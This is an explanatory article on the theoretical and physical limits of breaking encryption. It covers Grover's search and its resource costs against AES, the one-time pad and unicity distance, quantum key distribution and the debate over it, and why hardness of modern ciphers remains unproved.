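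Lloyd applied the same theorem to the whole universe. He multiplied the density of matter by c² to get the energy in each cubic metre, multiplied that by the volume light has had time to cross and by the age of the universe, and then divided by Planck's constant. This gives at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, on 10^90 bits, or 10^120 bits if gravity can also store information. He estimated that all the computers ever made had performed no more than about 2 × 10^31 operations by 2001. *Universal Limits on Computation* finds a comparable limit for the future, because the accelerating expansion of the universe puts most matter permanently out of reach.

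A search of all 256-bit keys takes about 10^77 steps, well within the cosmic limit. A search of all 512-bit keys takes 10^154 steps, which exceeds the limit by a factor of 10^34. The search reaches the limit at a key length of about 400 bits. This limit applies to every kind of computer, but only if the attacker takes at least one step per key.

### Grover's quantum search

A quantum computer can search for a key in fewer steps than there are keys. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that searches N possibilities in about (π/4)√N steps. A quantum computer can hold a combination of all the keys, but measuring it gives just one of them at random, so the computer can't simply try every key at once and read off the right one, as popular accounts sometimes suggest. Grover's algorithm gradually raises the chance that the measurement will give the right key.

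Each key has an amplitude, a number that may be negative and whose square is the probability of measuring that key. All the amplitudes start at 1/√N. Each iteration tests the keys and reverses the sign of the right key's amplitude. It then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, so that those below the average end up the same distance above it.

With four keys, every amplitude starts at 1/2. The test changes the right key's amplitude to −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. Reflecting each amplitude about this average changes −1/2 to 1 and each remaining 1/2 to 0, so a measurement is certain to give the right key. With a larger number of keys, N, each iteration at first raises the right key's amplitude by about 2/√N, so the search takes on the order of √N iterations. Too many iterations lower the probability of measuring the right key.

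The test is a quantum form of Bennett's procedure. The computer encrypts the known plaintext under the combination of keys, compares the result with the known ciphertext, and then runs the encryption backwards to clear the work area. Leftover data would stop the amplitudes from combining correctly, which is a second reason the work area must be cleared.

Grover's algorithm works on any cipher, since it uses the cipher only to check keys. Shor's algorithm, which threatens RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, exploits mathematical structure that AES is not known to have.

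### Why nobody can improve on it

Grover's method is the best possible for an attacker who treats the cipher as a black box that takes a key and returns only "right" or "wrong". Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that any quantum algorithm needs on the order of √N queries to find the right key among N. They proved this before Grover found an algorithm that achieves the bound.

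The proof compares two boxes. The first rejects every key, and an algorithm queries it T times. Each query can spread over many keys, but its weights add up to one, so the T queries have a total weight of T to share among N keys. At least one key therefore receives no more than T/N. The second box accepts that key and rejects all the others. Because amplitudes are square roots of weights, adding up the effect of all the queries shows that switching boxes changes the algorithm's final state by at most about 2T/√N. Unless T is comparable to √N, this change is too small for a measurement to distinguish the box that accepts a key from the box that accepts none.

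*An information-theoretic analysis of Grover's algorithm* describes how others tightened the result. Boyer and colleagues showed that the number of queries still grows with the square root of N even if a 50% chance of failure is acceptable. Christof Zalka then proved, in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, that for any number of queries up to about (π/4)√N, Grover's algorithm gives the highest possible probability of success. No person or AI system, however intelligent, can beat this limit while treating the cipher as a black box. Greater intelligence could help only by finding a weakness in the cipher's design, which is public.

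Zalka also proved that parallel machines speed up a quantum search less than an ordinary one. A thousand machines finish an ordinary search a thousand times sooner. In a quantum search, they can do no better than divide the keys among themselves. Each then has N/1,000 keys to search, which takes √(N/1,000) steps, so the job finishes only about 32 times sooner. In general, finishing k times sooner takes k² machines. The quantum speedup comes from a long unbroken series of iterations, so splitting up the search loses much of it. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) presents a parallel scheme that beats the standard one, but the gain becomes negligible as the number of keys grows.

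### What it would take against AES

For AES-128, Grover's algorithm needs 1.4 × 10^19 iterations, and for AES-256 it needs 2.7 × 10^38. If each iteration erases one bit at room temperature, the minimum energy for finding a 256-bit key falls from 3.3 × 10^56 joules to 7.7 × 10^17 joules. That is about 210 terawatt-hours, less than the minimum for trying every 128-bit key on an ordinary computer.

Time is a much greater obstacle. At a billion iterations a second, one machine would take about 460 years to find an AES-128 key and 8.5 × 10^21 years to find an AES-256 key. Finding the AES-128 key in ten years would require about 2,100 such machines, each far beyond anything that exists.

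Each iteration takes many operations. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) cites a circuit for the AES-128 test that needs 2,086 sequential operations and 2,817 qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. Later designs shorten the sequence or use fewer qubits. With the cited circuit, the full AES-128 search needs 3 × 10^22 sequential operations, and running a billion iterations a second would require two trillion sequential operations a second.

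These figures also assume perfect qubits. Real qubits make errors so often that a quantum computer must combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit and check them constantly. Estimates for superconducting machines commonly assume around 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit and about a microsecond for each round of checks. On those assumptions, the machine above would need 2.8 million physical qubits. Even at one logical operation per round, which is generous, it would take nearly a billion years to find an AES-128 key. Finding the key within ten years would take about 9 × 10^15 of these machines.

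| | AES-128 | AES-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Grover iterations | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2.7 × 10^38 |
| One machine, a billion iterations a second | 460 years | 8.5 × 10^21 years |
| Such machines needed to finish in ten years | 2,100 | 7 × 10^41 |
| One machine, a microsecond per operation | 960 million years | 1.8 × 10^28 years |

The last row uses the AES-128 circuit for both ciphers, so it understates the time for AES-256, which has more rounds.

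Error correction also uses energy. In common designs, about half the physical qubits are there to detect errors, and the machine measures and resets them in every round. If each reset erases one bit at room temperature, the minimum energy for a quantum search of AES-256 keys rises from 7.7 × 10^17 joules to about 2 × 10^27, as much as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 400 years. That is still 10^29 times less than the minimum for an ordinary search.

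NIST's standard for judging post-quantum schemes accounts for the limits on parallel search. It assumes that a quantum attacker can run only a certain number of operations in sequence before having to split the search. *Quantum Circuit Realization and Grover Cryptanalysis of the Hybrid ARX-SPN Cipher GFSPX* (2026) lists NIST's three limits as 2^40, 2^64 and 2^96 operations, or roughly a year, a decade and a millennium of computing. At the 2^40 limit, NIST's formula gives 2^130 quantum gates for an attack on AES-128, about 8,000 times fewer than the 2^143 gates of an ordinary search. But one error-corrected gate occupies a thousand or more physical qubits for at least a microsecond, so it probably uses more resources than 8,000 ordinary gates, which would cancel the saving. At the 2^64 limit, the quantum attack needs 137 billion times fewer gates, and that advantage could survive error correction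 if anyone built hardware fast enough to run 2^64 operations in sequence in about a decade.

*Resource Constraint Estimation of In-Quantum Implementated Mini-AES* (2025) repeats the common rule of thumb that Grover's algorithm halves the security level, leaving AES-128 with 64 bits and AES-256 with 128. The rule is correct as a count of iterations, but it understates the difficulty of the attack. A well-funded attacker could perform 2^64 operations on ordinary hardware by spreading them over many machines, whereas 2^64 Grover iterations have to run mostly in sequence on a machine that nobody knows how to build.

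### The cheapest defence

Users who want to be safe from quantum search even under the rule of thumb can double the length of their keys. Going from AES-128 to AES-256 multiplies the work of an ordinary search by 2^128 and that of a Grover search by 2^64. Encrypting a message takes only about 40% more work, because the number of rounds rises from 10 to 14. A quantum computer that could find an AES-128 key in one second by Grover search would need 585 billion years to find an AES-256 key at the same speed.

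A small increase in key length gives more protection than any physical law. Reversible computing avoids the Landauer bound, and the Margolus–Levitin limit would allow an Earth-sized computer to search all 256-bit keys in days. Even Lloyd's limit for the universe would allow a Grover search for a 512-bit key, which takes about 10^77 iterations. Putting Grover's algorithm beyond that limit too would take a key of about 800 bits, or 100 bytes.

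## Which forms of encryption can no adversary break?

The one-time pad is a cipher that no adversary can break from the ciphertext, because the ciphertext fits all messages of the same length equally well. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. Encryption this secure requires a secret key about as long as the message, so few people use it, and some who did made mistakes that let others read their messages. An ordinary cipher with an 800-bit key would put exhaustive search beyond the computing capacity of the universe, but it would not rule out a cleverer attack.

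### Perfect secrecy

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, set out the theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He assumed an attacker who has unlimited time and starts with some idea of how likely each possible message is. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext never changes those probabilities. For example, an attacker who thought there was a 70% chance that the message was an order to attack would still put the chance at 70% after intercepting the ciphertext.

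By Bayes' rule, the probability of a message M given a ciphertext C is P(M) × P(C|M) / P(C). This equals P(M), the probability before the interception, exactly when P(C|M) = P(C). For this to hold for every message, the cipher must be equally likely to produce C from each of them.

The attacker still learns that someone sent a message, and usually how long it was. To hide whether there was a real message, Shannon suggested encrypting a "blank" one when there was nothing to send. The attacker can also still use outside knowledge. An AI system that could predict the message from news reports could still do so, but the ciphertext would not improve its prediction.

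### The one-time pad

In a one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a random key that is as long as the message and use it only once. To encrypt a message written in letters, the sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each key letter to the matching message letter, and subtracts 26 from any total above 25. With the key XMCKLQ, the message ATTACK becomes XFVKNA. The second letter of the message, T (19), plus the second letter of the key, M (12), gives 31, which becomes 5, or F. Computers do the same with bits.

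Other keys turn other messages into the same ciphertext:

| Message | Key | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| ATTACK | XMCKLQ | XFVKNA |
| DEFEND | UBQGAX | XFVKNA |
| RETIRE | GBCCWW | XFVKNA |

An attacker who tries all 309 million six-letter keys will get every six-letter string exactly once. All the keys were equally likely, so the list gives no hint of which string is the real message.

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy always requires this much key. Any given ciphertext must be a possible encryption of every message, or an attacker who saw it could rule some messages out. Each key decrypts that ciphertext to only one message, so there must be at least as many keys as messages.

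When some messages are more likely than others, the proof uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A choice among options with probabilities p has entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p, so a random 256-bit key has 256 bits of entropy. Perfect secrecy means that seeing the ciphertext C doesn't change the uncertainty about the message M, so H(M) = H(M|C). Anyone who has the ciphertext and the key K can read the message, so once the ciphertext is known, the message can't be more uncertain than the key, and H(M|C) ≤ H(K|C). Seeing the ciphertext can't make the key more uncertain, so H(K|C) ≤ H(K). Together, these show that H(M) ≤ H(K), which means the key must have at least as much entropy as the message.

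A 256-bit key can give perfect secrecy to at most 256 bits of information. Compressing a message before encrypting it removes predictable material and so shortens the key needed, but Shannon showed that the key can't be shorter than the amount of information in the message.

### How much ciphertext fixes the key

If the key is shorter than the message, each extra letter of ciphertext rules out more keys. Shannon showed this with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same amount and has only 26 keys. He opened a book at random and took the text beginning "creases to". With three letters of ciphertext, four decryptions were still reasonably likely. With four letters, there were two, and the wrong one, PERN, was more likely (63%) than the right one, CREA (37%). With five letters, only CREAS was left.

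The same reasoning works for any cipher in which a wrong key produces what looks like random text. There are 26^n strings of n letters, or about 2^(4.7n), but only about 2^(1.5n) of them are plausible English. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy D, and *Revisiting the Unicity Distance through a Channel Transmission Perspective* (2024) uses the same figure. A wrong key gives plausible English with a probability of about 2^(−nD). With 2^H(K) keys to try, about 2^(H(K) − nD) wrong ones will pass. That number falls to one when n reaches

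U = H(K)/D,

which Shannon called the unicity distance.

The unicity distance, U, is the length of ciphertext at which an attacker can expect only one key to produce plausible text. It equals the key length in bits divided by D, the redundancy of each character. For a 256-bit key and a cipher that works on the 26 letters, U is 256/3.2, or 80 letters. Computers store each character in eight bits, and English text uses few of the 256 possible values, so D rises to 6.8 bits per character and U falls to 37.6 characters. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) gives the same figure for a 256-bit key. For a 128-bit key, U is 18.8 characters. If an attacker has 20 characters encrypted under a 256-bit key, about 2^120 wrong keys still produce plausible English. With 48 characters, or three AES blocks, the chance that even one wrong key does so is below one in 10^21.

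Language models provide newer estimates of how predictable English is. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives a figure consistent with Shannon's estimate of about one bit of information per character. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that models predict the next character better as they see more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. On ordinary web text, three of the four models they tested agreed closely at long range, and none showed signs of levelling off. But better prediction hardly changes the unicity distance. Even if a model could predict English perfectly, D could not exceed the eight bits that store each character, so U would fall by only about six characters, to 32.

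Nearly every encrypted message in use is longer than the unicity distance. A web page sent over TLS contains thousands of characters, and the tag that exposes tampering gives the attacker another way to check a guessed key, even if the page itself is random data. Public-key methods reveal still more. An RSA public key is a product of two primes, so it determines the private key before anyone has sent a message. In Diffie–Hellman, the public values g^a and g^b determine the shared secret. In all these cases the attacker has enough information to identify the key, and only the amount of computation required prevents it. Schneier stresses that the unicity distance does not measure that computation, so a cipher with a unicity distance of 38 characters can still be infeasible to break.

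The formula can also help check claimed decipherments, including any by AI systems. Shannon considered a solution trustworthy if the ciphertext was much longer than the unicity distance, and highly suspicious if the ciphertext was about as long or shorter. A fluent reading of a very short ciphertext may be one of many that fit.

### Reused, predictable and undelivered pads

A one-time pad guarantees secrecy only if it is used once. If two messages are encrypted with the same pad, subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the messages. Each letter of the difference can give up to 4.7 bits of information, while a pair of English letters, one from each message, contains only about three, so a long enough difference normally determines both texts. To recover them, a codebreaker guesses a likely word in one message, works out what the other would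 have to contain at the same position, and checks whether it makes sense.

Soviet intelligence reused one-time pad pages during the Second World War. Its officers converted messages to digits with a codebook and then added digits from the pads. In early 1942, under wartime pressure, the makers of the pads printed duplicate copies of thousands of pages. US Army codebreakers began studying the traffic in 1943 and noticed the repeated keys. Their project, later named Venona, ran until 1980 and recovered all or part of about 3,000 messages, which helped to identify the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs. The work took years because the codebreakers also had to reconstruct the codebooks. They could not read messages encrypted with pages that were used only once.

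A pad also fails if its key is predictable. During the same war, US codebreakers read a German diplomatic system because the machine that produced its pads did not generate random digits. A program makes the same error if it expands a 128-bit starting value into a gigabyte of "pad". The key still has at most 128 bits of entropy, so about 19 characters of encrypted English are enough to determine it.

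Even a perfect one-time pad has to reach both users secretly. For the Moscow–Washington hotline, set up in 1963, each government delivered key tapes through its embassy. That is practical for two governments, but not for a browser that connects to hundreds of websites a day. Every pair of users would need a separate pad, and a video call that sends one megabyte a second would use up a one-terabyte pad in under twelve days. A thief could also copy the drive that holds the pad.

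### Authentication, shared secrets and noise

Perfect secrecy doesn't stop tampering. Someone who guesses that XFVKNA means ATTACK can add the difference between DEFEND and ATTACK to the ciphertext, letter by letter, and send AQHOYT instead. The receiver will decrypt that as DEFEND.

Around 1980, Mark Wegman and Larry Carter published a way to prevent this. In a simple version, the sender and receiver share two secret random numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1, where p is a large prime. The sender attaches the tag t = am + b to a message m, keeping only the remainder after division by p. An attacker who sees m and t can't work out a, because exactly one b fits each possible a. To forge a tag for another message m′, the attacker needs t + a(m′ − m), which is equally likely to be any of the p values. The attacker can therefore do no better than a blind guess, which succeeds with probability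 1/p.

For longer messages, the sender splits the text into L blocks and uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial in a. The chance of forgery is then at most L/p, or about 2^−108 for a million blocks and p near 2^128. The users can keep a for many messages but need a new b for each one. Authentication therefore needs far less key than encryption does, although a forger could always guess a valid tag. A common mode of AES uses tags of this kind but generates b with AES, so its guarantee is only computational.

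Secret sharing also holds against unlimited computing power. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme splits a secret among several people so that any k of them can recover it and any k − 1 learn nothing. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The dealer picks a random slope, say 4, and hands out points on the line y = 7 + 4x, replacing each y with its remainder after division by 11: (1, 0), (2, 4) and (3, 8). Using the same arithmetic, any two people can work out the line from their points and find its value at x = 0, which is 7. A person with only one point learns nothing, because for every possible secret there is a line that passes through that point. To require k people instead of two, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. The scheme protects a stored key against the theft of fewer than k shares, but not against a compromised computer that puts the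 shares together.

Two people who share no key can't create one by public discussion alone if an eavesdropper hears everything and has unlimited computing power. Ueli Maurer showed in 1993 that noise can let them create one. Suppose a sender broadcasts random bits, the receiver mishears 20% of them and an eavesdropper mishears only 10%, with independent errors. The sender picks a new secret bit, adds it to each of five broadcast bits (counting 1 + 1 as 0), and announces the five results. The receiver subtracts the five bits as he heard them and keeps the block only if all five answers agree. About a third of the blocks survive, and in those he has the wrong bit about 0.1% of the time. The eavesdropper can't choose which blocks to keep, so her best guess is wrong about 0.9% of the time, even though she started with better reception. The sender and receiver can then correct their remaining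 errors and condense many such bits into a shorter key that she knows almost nothing about. The guarantee depends on the noise, so an eavesdropper with a much better antenna than they assumed could defeat it.

### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) uses quantum physics to limit what an eavesdropper can learn. Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published the first scheme in 1984. The sender transmits single photons, each carrying a random bit in one of two encodings, such as upright or diagonal polarisation. The receiver picks an encoding at random for each measurement. A wrong choice gives a random result and destroys the original bit. Afterwards the two publicly compare their encodings, but not their bits, and keep only the bits whose encodings match, which is about half of them.

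An eavesdropper can't copy an unknown photon, so she has to measure it and send a replacement. She picks the wrong encoding half the time, and half of those replacements give the receiver the wrong bit, so a quarter of the kept bits are wrong. If the users compare 100 bits, her chance of causing no errors is about 3 in 10 trillion. Real equipment also causes some errors, but the users assume that an eavesdropper caused all of them. They calculate how much she could have learned and condense the remaining bits enough to remove that knowledge. If there are too many errors, they abandon the key.

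Like Diffie–Hellman, QKD does not by itself stop an interceptor from posing as each user to the other. *On Post-Quantum Cryptography Authentication for Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) states that the security guarantee requires an authenticated channel. Users who already share a short secret can authenticate their discussion with Wegman–Carter tags and save part of each new key for the next exchange. Others can use digital signatures, whose security is computational. Even with signatures, an attacker has to break the authentication while the exchange is running. Recording the exchange and breaking the signatures years later reveals nothing about the key, a property that *Rigorous Security Proofs for Practical Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) calls "everlasting security".

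The guarantee covers the key, but not necessarily the message. The designs surveyed in *Combining Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum Key Distribution* (Alotaibi, Fetais and Al-Kuwari, 2026) pass the key to a symmetric cipher. If that cipher is AES, the message is only as safe as AES. The full guarantee would extend to the message only if the key were used as a one-time pad, which requires as much key as data.

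### The case against QKD, and the replies

Government security agencies mostly advise against QKD. The US National Security Agency published its guidance in October 2020 (NSA 2020), and its *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* still rules out QKD for national security systems unless its limitations can be overcome. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, said in *Quantum networking technologies* (August 2025) that it would not support QKD for government or military use, and advised other organisations not to rely on it alone. Both agencies prefer post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers. France's ANSSI allows for a few niche uses, such as an extra layer of protection on point-to-point links (*Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?*).

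One objection to QKD is that it does not authenticate its users. Renner and Wolf (2023), in *The debate over QKD*, reply that no cryptography can authenticate users without a shared secret or a trusted third party. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the NCSC's practical point. Shared secrets are difficult to distribute and manage in a large network, and a network that authenticates users with post-quantum signatures instead could also use post-quantum key agreement.

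The objections about cost and distance are harder to dispute. QKD needs special optical equipment, and Alotaibi and colleagues put its range at tens to a few hundred kilometres per span. Longer routes go through relay stations that hold the keys in readable form, so users have to trust whoever runs the stations. Renner and Wolf accept that this is a problem today, but they expect it to be solved by quantum repeaters, which would pass on quantum states without having access to the key. When they wrote, nobody had built a repeater that outperformed a direct link. The NSA also warns that an attacker can block a link by disturbing it. Renner and Wolf answer that a future network could reroute the traffic.

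The NSA also argues that a proof about ideal devices gives little assurance about real ones, and cites attacks on QKD hardware going back to 2001. In one type, the attacker shines a bright pulse into the transmitter and reads its settings from the reflected light, without measuring the photons that carry the key. Renner and Wolf themselves rate present understanding of QKD's implementation security as "bad". Their long-term answer is device-independent QKD, in which users test the measured results and so need to assume very little about the equipment. They call this technology preliminary.

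Their strongest argument is that post-quantum methods, the alternative, depend on mathematical problems that nobody has proved hard. In 2022, an attack running on a single processor core broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's selection process. A better algorithm would not weaken a proof based on physics. *Applicability of QKD* (2023), a reply to the NSA from the QKD vendor Terra Quantum, concludes that the two approaches complement each other. Progress in AI adds to both sides' concerns. The quantum algorithm that Anthropic announced on 30 November is the sort of advance Renner and Wolf warn about, even though it is too slow to use. But an AI system good at finding flaws in equipment would probably find more in young optical hardware than in software that people have studied for years.

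Users can mix a QKD key with a post-quantum key so that the result stays secret if either one does. Alotaibi and colleagues warn that a badly designed mixing step can let a compromised key weaken the other, and that a flaw in a shared key-management system can expose both. There is little operational experience so far. In an independent study commissioned by Britain's science and technology ministry (DSIT, 2026), the consultancy Technopolis found QKD only in research, testbeds and pilot projects. The users interviewed thought it best suited to a few high-value connections, such as those between critical infrastructure sites.

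## Has anyone proved that modern encryption is hard to break?

No one has proved that AES, RSA, elliptic-curve cryptography or ML-KEM is hard to break, or even that secure encryption with short keys is possible. Cryptographers can prove only that breaking a particular system is at least as hard as solving a particular mathematical problem. The difficulty of that problem is still a conjecture, which could be false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the best-known conjectures about hard problems, although no cipher in use relied on it.

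### P versus NP

A computer can easily check whether an encryption key is correct, even though finding the key may be hard. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. It is also in P if a computer can find a solution in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same. If they are, every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time, including finding encryption keys.

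Breaking a cipher can be expressed as a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which means deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes a logical formula true. Any cipher can be rewritten as such a formula, with one variable for the output of each logic gate. For an OR gate with inputs x and y and output z, three conditions force z to have the right value: (not x or z), (not y or z), and (x or y or not z). An attacker who fills in a known plaintext and its ciphertext can read a matching key off any solution.

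A compact circuit for AES-128 has about 33,000 gates, so the formula has about 2^15 variables. A SAT algorithm that took n³ steps would find the key in 2^45 steps, or about ten hours at a billion steps a second. But one that took n^9 steps would need 2^135, which is more than the 2^128 possible keys. A proof that P equals NP would therefore threaten AES only if it came with an algorithm that was fast at this size.

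### Hard on typical inputs

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. A proof of this would show that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of SAT, but a polynomial-time algorithm might still solve nearly all of them. Encryption needs problems that are hard on typical inputs, because users choose their keys at random.

A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in the cases an encryption system uses. In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the earliest public-key systems, which relied on the difficulty of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. In the worst case this problem, called subset-sum, is as hard as anything in NP. But the lists their keys produced had a hidden pattern, and in 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time attack on the basic version. Nobody has shown that factoring or discrete logarithms are as hard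 as anything in NP, even in the worst case, so both could turn out to be easy even if P and NP are different.

Cryptographers need a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical inputs. More exactly, f is one-way if a computer can calculate f(x) in polynomial time, but every polynomial-time algorithm that receives f(x) for a random x has a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. "Negligible" means the chance eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and the same fraction for every other fixed power of n, as the input length n grows. Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate one-way function.

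If one-way functions exist, P and NP are different, because a polynomial-time algorithm for NP problems could invert any such function. Nobody has proved the converse. Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that encryption with keys shorter than the message requires one-way functions, unless it only needs to be secure against attackers with limited information. So anyone who proved that a cipher design stays secure as its keys grow would also prove that P and NP are different.

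### What a security reduction proves

When cryptographers call a system "provably secure", they usually mean it has a security reduction, a procedure that would turn any successful attack on the system into a solution to some problem they believe is hard.

Michael Rabin gave a simple example in 1979. His system multiplies two secret primes to get a public number N, and encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by N. Decrypting means finding a square root in this arithmetic. Suppose someone has a device that finds such roots and wants to factor 77. They pick a number such as 9, square it to get 81, and give the device the remainder, 4. The number 4 has four square roots here: 2, 9, 68 and 75. The device receives only the 4, not the number they picked, so half the time it returns 2 or 75. If it returns 2, subtracting it from 9 gives 7, a factor of 77. Anyone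 who can find these square roots can therefore factor N in a few attempts.

Rabin's proof shows that any method of decrypting his system's messages from the public key alone could also be used for factoring. It doesn't show that factoring is hard, but a century of failed attempts to find a fast way to factor counts as evidence that the system is secure. RSA doesn't have even this guarantee, since nobody has shown that decrypting RSA messages requires factoring.

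Lattice cryptography has proofs that relate the difficulty of typical cases to that of worst cases. In Module-LWE, the problem behind ML-KEM, the attacker must find a secret from many equations that each contain a small error. *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes a proof by Adeline Langlois and Damien Stehlé that a method for solving typical instances would also solve the worst cases of certain problems on structured lattices. Breaking random keys would then be at least as hard as solving those worst cases, but even the worst cases may be easy.

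How much a reduction guarantees for real keys depends on its conditions and its efficiency. *Beyond LWE* also describes a theorem by Boudgoust and colleagues for short secrets, which ML-KEM uses as well. The theorem requires the number of components in the secret, called the rank, to be at least logarithmic in the size of each component. ML-KEM has ranks of only two to four, with a component size of 256, so it is doubtful how much a theorem about growing ranks applies to it. A reduction can also give a weaker guarantee because converting an attack into a solution adds steps. If a reduction turns an attack of T steps into a solution of 2^40 × T steps, and the problem takes 2^128 steps to solve, the reduction guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^88 steps.

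### Why hardness is so difficult to prove

One fast algorithm is enough to prove that a problem is easy, but a proof of hardness has to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. A 2025 journal article claimed to prove that SAT requires exhaustive search, and therefore that P and NP are different. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that the argument made an unjustified assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

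The proven lower bounds are tiny. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang showed that computing a certain function of n bits requires at least about 3.1n logic gates, a record for unrestricted circuits. For 256 bits, that is about 800 gates. A useful guarantee for AES would have to be closer to 2^100 gates.

AI systems have begun to contribute, but their bounds are also small. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a lower bound for the permanent of an n × n grid of numbers. To calculate the permanent, one picks one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for every possible choice. OpenAI claims that any arithmetic formula for the permanent must have a size of at least the order of n⁴/log n. For a 100 × 100 grid, that is about 15 million operations, ignoring constant factors, while the best known formulas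 use more than 2^100.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained part of the difficulty in 1994. They noticed that the successful proofs about circuits at the time all followed a similar pattern, which they called a natural proof. Such a proof identifies a property with three features:

- No function with a small circuit has the property.
- A sizeable share of all functions do have it.
- A computer can check for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's full table of values.

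If sufficiently strong pseudorandom functions exist, no "natural" proof can show that NP problems need large circuits. A natural proof relies on an efficiently checkable property that many random functions have and that no function with a small circuit has. A pseudorandom function has a secret key and a small circuit, and an attacker can't distinguish its outputs from random ones. Designers want ciphers to behave like this. But an attacker could break the function by checking for the property, because a truly random function would often have it and the pseudorandom function would not. Other kinds of proof might still work, but nobody has found one that comes close to settling P versus NP.

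### A real lower bound, for generic groups

In 1997, Victor Shoup proved a strong lower bound for the discrete logarithm problem in a group by restricting what the attacker can do. A group is a set with an operation for combining its elements, such as the points on an elliptic curve. Shoup's attacker sees each element only as a random label. The attacker can ask for the label of the combination of two elements, but the labels reveal only whether two elements are the same.

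Let the group have a prime number p of elements and let x be the secret logarithm. Every element the attacker can produce corresponds to an expression a + bx, with a and b known. The attacker learns something useful only when two different expressions have the same label, which means that a + bx = a′ + b′x. At most one value of x satisfies this. The attacker can form about m²/2 pairs from m elements, so the chance that at least one pair matches is at most about m²/(2p).

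For a 256-bit elliptic curve, p is about 2^256. An attacker who performs 2^100 group operations has about a 2^−57 chance of success, or one in 10^17, and would need about 2^128 operations for a good chance of success. This holds however much the attacker computes between operations, so greater intelligence doesn't help. Known methods reach the bound, so it can't be improved.

But real group elements have structure that random labels lack. When Diffie–Hellman uses ordinary numbers modulo a prime, an attacker can factor some of those numbers into small primes and combine the results. For a 1,024-bit prime, this reduces the work from as much as 2^512 operations to about 2^80. Nobody knows a comparable trick for well-chosen elliptic curves, but Shoup's theorem doesn't exclude one, because a point on a curve has coordinates that an attacker can study. Like the limit on Grover's search, the theorem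 shows that an attacker has to use some feature of the real system to do better. It doesn't cover quantum computers.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, all still consistent with what mathematicians know. He imagined a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting problems that Gauss can't solve and then showing the class the answers.

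| World | What is true in it | Symmetric ciphers and signatures | Public-key encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly so, with fast algorithms | No | No |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on typical inputs | No | No |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on typical inputs, but there are no one-way functions | No | No |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist | Yes | No |
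| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Yes | Yes |

In Algorithmica, Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check. In Heuristica, some problems are hard for him, but the teacher would need about as long to find one as Gauss would need to solve it. Pessiland is the worst of the five worlds. The teacher can easily set problems that Gauss can't solve but doesn't know the answers either, so people have neither fast algorithms nor encryption. Only methods that are secure against unlimited computing power, such as the one-time pad and Shamir's secret sharing, work in all five.

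In Minicrypt one-way functions exist, so the teacher can create hard problems together with their answers. That is enough to build symmetric ciphers and signatures. In a scheme by Leslie Lamport, someone preparing to sign one bit picks two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1, applies a one-way function f to each, and publishes the results. To sign, they reveal the secret for the bit they want. Anyone can check it by applying f, but a forger would have to invert f to find the other secret. Signing a 256-bit fingerprint of a message this way takes 512 secrets. Each set of secrets can sign only one message, though later designs remove that restriction.

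People in Minicrypt could still encrypt their hard drives and verify software updates, but they could not agree on a secret with a stranger over an open line, as every browser now does. They would need to exchange keys in advance, or rely on a server that shares a key with each of them and could read everything they send.

In the 1970s, Merkle found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a public channel, though with limited security. One person sends 2^40 puzzles, each hiding a number and a key and taking 2^40 steps to solve. The other person solves one at random and announces its number, so both know the same key. An eavesdropper has to solve half the puzzles on average, which takes 2^79 steps. At 32 bytes each, the puzzles would fill 35 terabytes, and a machine as fast as the Bitcoin network could still find the key in ten minutes. Impagliazzo and Rudich showed in 1989 that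 no method can build full key agreement from a one-way function if it uses the function only as a black box.

In Cryptomania, the teacher can discuss an answer with a favourite pupil in front of the whole class without Gauss understanding it. Internet security relies on the assumption that we live in this world, but nobody has proved that we don't live in Algorithmica, where efficient algorithms could break this kind of encryption.

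### Does complexity theory protect encryption from AI?

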